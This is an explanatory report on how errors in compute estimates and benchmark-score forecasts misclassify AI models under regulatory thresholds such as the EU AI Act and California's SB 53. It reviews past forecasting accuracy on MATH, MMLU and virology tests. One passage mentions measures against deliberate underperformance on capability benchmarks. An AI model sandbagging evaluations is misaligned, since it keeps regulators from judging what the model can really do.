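# How sensitive regulatory capability thresholds are to errors in benchmark extrapolation

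## What are regulatory thresholds for AI models, and where do they rely on forecasts?

A regulatory threshold for AI models is a criterion in a law or policy that determines which models create extra duties for their developers. A developer whose model falls below the threshold may owe the authorities little more than some documentation, while one whose model exceeds it may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Legislators want those duties to apply before a model does damage, so someone has to classify models early, sometimes before training has finished, and that requires forecasting. How much a forecasting error matters depends on what the threshold measures and who has to make the forecast.

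### Training compute, benchmarks and the two kinds of threshold

Most of these rules concern general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains such a model on a very large body of text, images or other data, adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until it performs well across many tasks. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). These totals have more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

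The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two formulas for a model's training compute. For many language models, compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes out at about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other formula multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. Developers plan most of these quantities in advance, which is a large part of why compute appeals to regulators.

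A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models in areas such as programming or biology. Benchmark scores are closer than compute to what a regulator cares about, but a model's score can only be forecast until the model exists and can be tested.

A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute, while a capability threshold is a set level of ability, which evaluators judge by benchmarks, expert tests or both. Rules based on either kind of threshold have a trigger measure, the quantity that determines whether the rule covers a model, and a target capability, the ability the rule is meant to address. A false negative occurs when the rule fails to cover a model that has the target capability, and a false positive occurs when it covers a model that lacks it.

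### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model's specifications don't show whether it meets this test, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

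The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the compute threshold or the procedure around it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a nonprofit's copy of the amending regulation, shows changes to many other parts of the law, including a postponement of the duties for high-risk AI systems.

A provider, in the Act's terms, is the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The provider may use the same notification to contest the classification by arguing that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because the classification exists to require safeguards.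 The duties that come with the classification apply until the Commission accepts the provider's argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that never crossed the compute line. Annex XIII of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, has seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
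- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission must presume to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

Some of the designation criteria describe a model's ability and others describe how widely it has spread, so a designated model need not be at the technical frontier. Its provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision, but only if it gives new reasons.

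For a model in the class, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists obligations that include model evaluation (including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave), assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reporting, and cybersecurity for both the model and the hardware it runs on. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to impose them on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions.

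The European Commission also uses a lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. According to the California Department of Technology, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The definition does not refer to the model's capabilities. The law's heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together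 with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter obligations, however large their models are.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups them with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

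Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their own safety frameworks, which rely mainly on capability thresholds. A typical threshold specifies an ability, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon, and calls for stronger safeguards once there is evidence that a model has that ability or is close to it.

### Where the forecasts enter

Adding up arithmetic operations sounds like bookkeeping. Yet a rule of this kind depends on predictions at four points, and different people make them.

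Legislators make a forecast when they choose a compute threshold. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act entered into force. It also says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP was therefore a prediction that the most advanced models would be above it and the rest below. The evidence for that prediction came from the market at the time. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission noted that a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models and estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions. California's legislators also wanted to cover frontier models but set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A model trained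 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to be among the world's most advanced under the EU law but is not a frontier model under California's.

Developers have to predict whether a planned training run will cross a compute threshold. The EU's *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, justifies this on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the compute up front, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission accordingly wants an estimate before the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, when there may be no model to examine. Providers with lower estimates have to keep monitoring their compute for the rest of the model's life. California's definition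 likewise covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass 10^26.

This forecast is easier than the others, but it is still uncertain. The European total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (training material that another model produces), even data that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Few companies know at the outset how much further training they will give a model a year after release, so the guidelines tolerate an error of 30% in either direction. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore use 1.04 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves it unclear whether the model will exceed the threshold, though this range is narrow for a quantity that people compare in factors of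 ten.

Whoever applies the rule must infer capability from the trigger measure. A compute total does not show whether a model can find flaws in software or plan a laboratory procedure, and the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A provider that contests its classification should submit the benchmark results it has or, for an unfinished model, "forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". A scaling analysis fits a curve to the scores of smaller models and extrapolates it, extending the trend beyond the data to a larger model. The Commission says it will take forecast scores into account, so an extrapolated test score can help determine whether a model carries the Act's heaviest duties.

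The level for comparison also changes over time, because "high-impact" means on a par with the most advanced models. The Commission compares a model with the state of the field at the time of notification, which may be months before the model is finished. A model that would have ranked among the leaders at notification may trail them by release.

Switching from compute to benchmarks would shorten this inference but not remove it, because a test score is also a proxy for what a model can do outside the test. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed using benchmarks to assess high-impact capabilities. They wanted an expert group to oversee the choice of tests, an update every six months, and measures against companies underperforming on purpose, which is not a problem when counting compute.

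Finally, anyone who relies on a threshold assumes that it will stay appropriate until it is revised. Algorithmic progress weakens that assumption from the day the law takes effect, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no deadline. An amendment also takes time to enter into force, because the European Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object and can add three more. The California Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes, so the figure of 10^26 stands until the Legislature amends it.

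### Two kinds of misclassification

A model can be misclassified under a regulatory threshold because its developer miscalculated the quantity it is based on. The developer might overestimate how efficiently its chips would run, leave out discarded synthetic data, or add an unplanned round of reinforcement learning. In each case, the reported number is wrong, and a careful audit could find the mistake.

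A compute total can also be correct but a poor indicator of the target capability. This can happen with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model. The guidelines let the provider leave out the compute used to train the parent, so a distilled model can have a total far below 10^25 FLOP and still have much of its parent's ability. If that ability is high-impact, the model is a false negative even though its compute was counted correctly. The Commission gives examples of the opposite case for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech and was trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds that threshold tenfold, but the guidelines exclude it because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

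The two kinds of error need different fixes. Better record-keeping and stricter audits reduce errors in the compute figure, which come mostly from the forecast about the planned run. They don't help when the figure is accurate but measures the wrong thing. This second kind of error usually results when legislators choose a poor threshold, when the inference from compute to capability fails, or when the threshold is out of date. The errors can also offset each other. A developer that overstates the compute of an unusually efficient model may accidentally put it on the correct side of the threshold.

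Capability thresholds are also subject to both errors. A grading fault produces a wrong score. If a model's training data included the test questions, its score can overstate what it can do even when testers record it correctly.

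## How does an error in a forecast turn into a misclassified model?

A forecasting error changes a model's legal status only when it moves the estimate across the threshold. If a model's training compute is a thousandth of the threshold, its developer can overestimate it tenfold without changing the model's status, but for a model just below the threshold, an error of a few percent can be enough. The risk of misclassifying a model therefore depends on the distance between the estimate and the threshold, and on the typical size of the error. Estimating how many models a rule will misclassify also requires knowing how many lie close to the threshold.

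### One model near the threshold

Manufacturers face the same problem when they check goods against a specification with imperfect instruments. JCGM (2012), an international committee that writes guides on measurement, sets out the calculation. In one of its examples, a metal container must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. A test puts its bursting strength at 509.7 kilopascals, with a standard deviation of 8.6. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the error. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds are smaller than one standard deviation and about 95% are smaller than two. The container's result is 2.3 standard deviations above the limit, so it had a 99% chance of meeting the specification.

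For training compute it helps to do this in orders of magnitude, because errors in compute tend to multiply. Taking logarithms to base 10 puts 10^25 FLOP at 25 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP at about 24.90. Let d be the estimate minus the threshold on this scale, and s the standard deviation of the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are as likely to be high as low, the chance that the model's true value is on the other side of the threshold is

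Φ(−|d| / s)

Here |d| is the distance without its sign, and Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The chance that an estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold is Φ(0), or 50%, when it is exactly on the threshold, 16% when it is one standard deviation away, and 2.3% when it is two standard deviations away.

Suppose a developer estimates that a planned training run will take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The distance d from the threshold is log10(0.8), or −0.097. If s is 0.15, so that a typical error is a factor of about 1.4, then |d|/s is 0.65 and the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 26%. If s is 0.05, a typical error of about 12%, then |d|/s is 1.94 and the chance is 2.6%. Reducing s to a third of its value reduces the chance to about a tenth, because large errors are very rare under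 a normal distribution.

Misclassifications may be less rare in practice. If there is also a 5% chance that the developer will double the compute after release, the risk in the second case rises from 2.6% to about 7.5%. About two-thirds of that risk comes from the possible doubling, which the bell curve leaves out. The formula becomes less reliable as the estimate moves away from the threshold and the probability it gives becomes very small.

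It also assumes that the estimate is the only evidence. JCGM's general method uses Bayes' theorem to combine a measurement with what the assessor already knew, and reduces to the simple formula when the assessor knew little. A regulator who had seen a developer's last three runs exceed their plans should centre the bell curve somewhat above the new estimate.

### How large the error in a compute estimate is

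A realistic value of s depends on who estimates the compute and when. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues tested the formula of six times parameters times tokens on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation that included the extra work of processing long texts gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%, or 0.03 orders of magnitude. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, estimates from parameters and tokens still agree with estimates from chips and hours to within a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude. Treating that factor as two standard deviations gives an s of about 0.15. A developer with complete records should have a much smaller s, perhaps 0.05 or less.

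Before training starts, even the developer has to estimate how much compute a run will use. Language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the chips' peak speed, which is a threefold range on its own. According to Erben and colleagues, the uncertainty is very high three to twelve months before training, when a company is planning its infrastructure, and still substantial while engineers are designing the model. A high-confidence estimate becomes possible once the company commits its resources, between a few days and two weeks before the run, and the figure is certain only when training ends. Over those months, the risk for a run estimated at 8 × 10^24 could fall from 26% to 3% without any change in the estimate.

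The 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines allows for some of this. Providers choose their own estimation method and judge for themselves whether the result is accurate to within 30%. If the true value is 30% above the estimate, the difference in orders of magnitude is log10(1.3), or 0.11, and if it is 30% below, the difference is log10(0.7), or −0.15. The two differ in size because subtracting 30% from a number changes it by a larger factor than adding 30% does.

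The guidelines do not specify how often the true figure should fall within the 30% margin, and the risk depends on this. A run estimated at 8 × 10^24 has about a 20% chance of exceeding 10^25 if the margin is one standard deviation, about 5% if it is a 95% range, and about 8% if it is a hard limit with every value inside it equally likely. Providers are supposed to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so a regulator could ask them what probability they attach to the margin.

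The margin also depends more on enforcement policy than on law. The European Commission says that its guidelines are not legally binding, although it will base enforcement on them, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A wrong compute estimate should be corrected automatically, because a provider below the threshold has to keep counting, so a mistake at the planning stage usually leads to a late notification. Errors about capability are not automatically corrected in this way.

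### Noise and bias across many models

A regulator wants to know how many models a rule will misclassify. That number depends on f, the share of all relevant models per order of magnitude near the threshold. If f is 0.4, a band one order of magnitude wide around the threshold contains 40% of the models.

Suppose the estimates for these models are too high by some amount e. The only models that this error misclassifies are those with true values less than e below the threshold, and their share is f × e. An error of the same size in the other direction misclassifies the same share from above the threshold. With errors of many sizes, the share misclassified is f times the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. For a normal distribution centred on zero, that average is √(2/π) × s, or about 0.8s, which gives

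share misclassified ≈ 0.8 × f × s

With f = 0.4 and s = 0.5, 16% of models are misclassified, half as false positives and half as false negatives. An s of 0.5 means a typical error of a factor of three. Careful bookkeeping should produce much smaller errors, but compute can be that far off as a guide to capability. Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as up to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Two models with the same pre-training compute can therefore differ in capability by more than a threefold difference in compute would suggest.

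If better measurement cuts s to a third, the share of models misclassified also falls to a third, whereas the risk fell tenfold for the single developer with an estimate of 8 × 10^24. However small the errors become, some models will still be close enough to the threshold that an error could misclassify them.

So far the errors have been noise, with high and low estimates equally common. A bias pushes every estimate the same way. If all estimates are too low by b orders of magnitude, every model with a true value between the threshold and b above it appears to be below, so

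share misclassified ≈ f × |b|

and all the mistakes are false negatives. With f = 0.4 and a bias of −0.5, the rule misses 20% of the models. If the estimates are too high by the same amount, it covers 20% of the models needlessly.

Compute estimates contain several biases of this kind. The simple formula for language models leaves out the computation that grows with text length, so it tends to undercount. When training mixes number formats on the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, accepting that this may overstate the total. They also consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. Adding up the compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest component gives 10^25. They favour the second method as a practical default, but the Commission's guidelines call for including the compute of all the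 combined weights. A developer that follows the wrong convention would be off by a factor of ten on every such model, even if its logs were accurate.

Averaging several independent estimates reduces noise but not a bias they share. A known bias is easy to remove by adjusting the estimates or moving the threshold, though neither change removes noise. When both are present, the share of models misclassified is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, because some of the noise pushes models back to the correct side. With f = 0.4, a bias of −0.5 and an s of 0.5, the formulas give 20% for the bias and 16% for the noise, but together they misclassify about 23% of the models. Nearly all of these mistakes, about 22% of the models, are false negatives.

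Forecasts of benchmark scores may rely on one extrapolated trend for every model released in a given year. An error in that trend biases all of that year's forecasts in the same direction, though nobody knows which direction in advance. The expected share misclassified is still 0.8 × f × s, or 16% in the example. But in any one year the regulator will either miss models or cover models needlessly, rather than make both mistakes at a rate of 8% each. About one time in three, the shared error will exceed one standard deviation and misclassify more than 20% of the models in the same direction.

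Both approximations assume that models are spread fairly evenly over the range that the errors can reach. With f = 0.4, an even spread includes all the models within 2.5 orders of magnitude. If the threshold is in the middle of that range, the formula that uses s is accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point when s is 0.5, but when s is 2 it gives 64% instead of the correct 38%. For a bias of three orders of magnitude, the other formula would give 120%, which is impossible.

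Even small forecast errors cause trouble when models are unevenly spaced around the threshold. Developers that want to avoid the extra duties may plan runs to finish just below it. If models crowd that side, unbiased noise produces mostly false positives, while crowding just above the threshold produces mostly false negatives. The formulas also give only averages, so a regulator with ten models to classify and an expected error rate of 16% could easily misclassify none of them, or three.

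### From a score to a date

Benchmark scores need a different scale, because they run from 0% to 100% and progress slows near the top. A convenient one is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% about 2.2. If scores rise along an S-shaped logistic curve over time, their log-odds rise in a straight line.

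The slope of that line converts an error in the score into an error in time:

error in years = error in log-odds / rise in log-odds per year

The same error in a forecast score causes a larger error in the forecast date when progress is slower. If the trend rises by 1.5 a year, a forecast that is 0.5 too high has the model reaching any given score four months too early. If the trend rises by only 0.75 a year, the same error makes the date eight months too early.

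The same error in percentage points can correspond to very different lengths of time at different places on the scale. The table shows how much time one point represents on a trend that rises by 1.5 a year.

| Change in score | Change in log-odds | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.04 | 10 days |
| 90% to 91% | 0.12 | 4 weeks |
| 95% to 96% | 0.23 | 8 weeks |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 | 5.6 months |

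A rise from 50% to 51% removes one failure in fifty, but a rise from 98% to 99% removes half of the failures. Similarly, a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the successes. An error of two points is therefore minor for a model that scores 50%, but for a model that scores 97%, two points up is equivalent to about nine months of progress and two points down to about four months. This makes a capability threshold near the top of a benchmark very sensitive to errors that would hardly matter in the middle. Converting points into months also assumes that 100% is attainable, but faulty questions lower the maximum score.

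Errors in compute can be converted into time in the same way. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute since 2010 at about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, an error of 0.15 orders of magnitude equals three months of growth, and an error of 0.5 equals ten months.

An error in the forecast date also translates into a number of misclassified models. Suppose developers release twelve relevant models a year, and a regulator schedules new duties for the date when it expects models to reach a dangerous level of ability. If models reach that level four months early, about four will come out before the duties apply. This calculation uses the formula for bias, with releases per year in place of the share of models per order of magnitude.

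### When one mistake costs more than the other

Comparing the best estimate with the threshold makes sense only if wrongly placing a model above the threshold is as bad as wrongly placing it below. JCGM calls this rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", and notes that people who use it usually also limit how uncertain the measurement may be. The EU's procedure for compute works in much the same way. The provider compares its estimate with 10^25, and the 30% margin limits the uncertainty.

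Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for unequal costs, which is to choose whichever decision has the lower expected cost. It can then be right to act on the less likely possibility. A bank may reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much more. For a threshold, let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, each compared with the correct decision. The rule should cover a model when the probability that it is really over the threshold exceeds

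C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If false negatives and false positives are equally bad, the rule should cover any model with more than a 50% chance of being over the threshold. If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

That cut-off is equivalent to a lower threshold. In a normal distribution, 10% of the probability lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so a model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold when its estimate is 1.28s below it. Lowering the threshold by 1.28s therefore covers every model with at least that chance. JCGM calls such a gap between the legal limit and the limit that inspectors apply a guard band. For a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the working threshold is 8.6 × 10^24 if s is 0.05, 6.4 × 10^24 if s is 0.15, and 2.3 × 10^24 if s is 0.5. The planned run of 8 × 10^24 would be covered in the last two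 cases but not in the first. If the regulator set the guard band by the quality of each estimate, a developer with good records could avoid needless duties.

Lowering the threshold makes the rule wrong more often but can reduce the total loss from its errors. In the earlier example, with f = 0.4 and s = 0.5, about eight of every hundred models were false positives and eight were false negatives. Moving the threshold down by 0.64 orders of magnitude changes those averages to 26.5 and 0.95, assuming models are just as dense that far below the original threshold. The share misclassified rises from 16% to more than 27%, but if a false positive counts as 1 unit of loss and a false negative as 9, the total loss falls from 80 units to 35. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to judge a rule meant to guard against serious harm.

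The ratio of nine to one is easy to miscalculate as ten to one by treating the duties as free when the model is dangerous. Suppose the duties cost 1 unit for any model and prevent 10 units of harm if the model has the target capability. Covering a harmless model wastes 1 unit. Missing a dangerous one allows 10 units of harm but saves 1 unit in compliance costs, so the net loss is 9. Elkan warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, and shows the mistake in a widely used data set on bank loans. The data set assigns no cost to refusing a bad customer and a cost of 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same either way.

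Regulators should also keep a guard band for noise separate from an allowance for bias. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude for future improvements in post-training. Those improvements can only make a model more capable, so the buffer corrects a predictable error in one direction. It would make sense even if false positives and false negatives were equally harmful. A regulator more worried about false negatives would need to lower the threshold further.

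How low to set the threshold depends mostly on how much harm a false positive does, and the two studies of compute thresholds differ on this. Heim and Koessler see the threshold as an initial filter. A model that crosses it gets closer scrutiny, and its developer can drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, so a false positive does fairly little harm and a low threshold is easier to justify. Erben and colleagues put more weight on the regulator's limited capacity to evaluate models, and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Their argument undermines the assumption that the harm from a false positive is a fixed proportion of the harm from a false negative. The first few false positives may create little more than some paperwork, but once the regulator has more models than it can examine properly, each additional one takes attention away from a model that may be dangerous.

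## How accurate have forecasts of AI benchmark scores been?

The best evidence on the size and direction of errors in forecasting benchmark scores comes from numerical forecasts that several groups have made since 2021 and that others could check. These forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. Some underestimates were off by several years, but a few forecasts predicted much faster progress than occurred.

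### The first forecasts on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that rewards forecasters for accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had released. Another was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether models could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

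The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, about three years later. On MMLU they forecast 57.1%, and the best system reached about 68%. Both outcomes were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on the video benchmark and somewhat slower on the altered images.

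Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions, which may explain part of the overconfidence but can't explain all of it. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, another group with a good record, around $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. The 2022 score of 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

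The 38-point error on MATH was also partly luck. Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been almost six points too high. The error in time would have been about the same, because MATH would still have passed 50% about three years earlier than forecast. When scores move in jumps, forecasts are easier to judge by when a score reaches a given level than by its value on one day.

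Forecasters did better in the second round, for June 2023. Steinhardt also registered a personal forecast for this round, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares it with the others. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so that forecast was slightly too high. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile, so Steinhardt's MMLU forecast was slightly too low. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as Steinhardt.

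Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated progress on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, about 14 points above the forecast, according to a reader's comment on Steinhardt's original post, *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. If the log-odds of the score had risen steadily between June 2022 and June 2023, it would have passed 72.5% about ten months before the forecast date.

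Steinhardt had also published the reasoning behind the forecasts. It identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but missed an important one, which is that larger models are usually trained on more data too. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code, but the forecasting question did not allow calculators. A legal threshold set on the same benchmark would need to specify which tools a model may use, because that choice changed the score by about 15 points.

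### Superforecasters and domain experts

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. In June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, brought some of them together with experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. This Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, scored them. On four AI questions, both groups had given the eventual outcome a low probability:

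| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event given a 10% chance can happen even if the forecast was good, but four such events are stronger evidence of a bad forecast. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities about 1 in 500. But the outcomes weren't independent, because general improvements in language models made all four more likely. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake about the pace of progress that affected all four forecasts.

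Some of the superforecasters' difficulty came from missing recent news. Steinhardt noted that in the tournament's first stage, they put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, apparently without taking Minerva into account. The record passed 55% in 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, after seeing more evidence and arguing with the experts.

The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. Participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Individual participants were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved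 accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

### When AI would match expert virologists

Another FRI study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), came much closer to the decision a regulator would face. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. For one question, they predicted when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses.

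*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that most forecasters thought AI would not match a group of top-performing virologists on a virology test until after 2030. Within months, the institute and SecureBio, one of the test's developers, found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. They dated the result to April 2025, so the typical forecast was too late by about five years or more. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. On the questions that matched each expert's specialty, o3 beat 94% of the experts.

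The median expert among the same participants put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. A regulator that accepted their forecasts might have scheduled stricter duties for 2030. If developers released twelve relevant models a year, about sixty could have come out between the actual crossing and the scheduled date. Any that matched the virologists would have been false negatives, even if every test had been scored correctly.

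It is less clear that crossing this line gave people much practical help in a laboratory. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, all skills involved in reconstructing a dangerous one. One group could use the internet, and the other also had language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 forecasters who did not yet know the results to predict them.

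The median forecast was that 27% of the group with language models would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% (about four people) did. For the internet-only group, the forecast was 12% and the outcome was 6.6% (about five people). Forecasters overestimated both the novices' ability and the benefit of AI, and the second mistake caused most of the 22-point error for the group with language models. Superforecasters predicted 16% for that group, while virologists, who had the most relevant knowledge, were the furthest off at 40%.

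In the same year, experts greatly underestimated how quickly AI would reach a virology score and greatly overestimated how quickly it would help beginners with laboratory work. The laboratory trial was small and tested models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about later ones. Still, a capability threshold for biological risk requires forecasts of both, and a correction that improved one forecast would have made the other worse.

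### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, runs a yearly forecasting survey. The 2025 survey drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter. They were not representative of general opinion, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

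The forecasts were close for two of the five benchmarks. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts on machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use (60% against a result of 72.6%), and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges (62% against 82%). The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, was too high, at 88% when the best model reached 80.9%.

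The error on Cybench was almost three times the error on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points, but measured in time, the SWE-bench Verified error was similar or larger. Cybench scores rose from 35% to 82% during 2025. If their log-odds rose steadily, they passed the forecast of 62% about six months before the end of the year. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower, and the score was already high. At the pace of 2025, models would have needed another five months to reach the forecast of 88% if the year's starting score was 55%, the best when the survey opened. They would have needed about thirteen months if the starting score was the 71.7% that o3 achieved soon afterwards.

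The forecasters explained their Cybench numbers partly by saying that AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, because these might attract scrutiny. A forecast of the best published score therefore depends on what companies choose to publish as well as on what their models can do. A legal threshold would give companies a stronger reason to hold results back.

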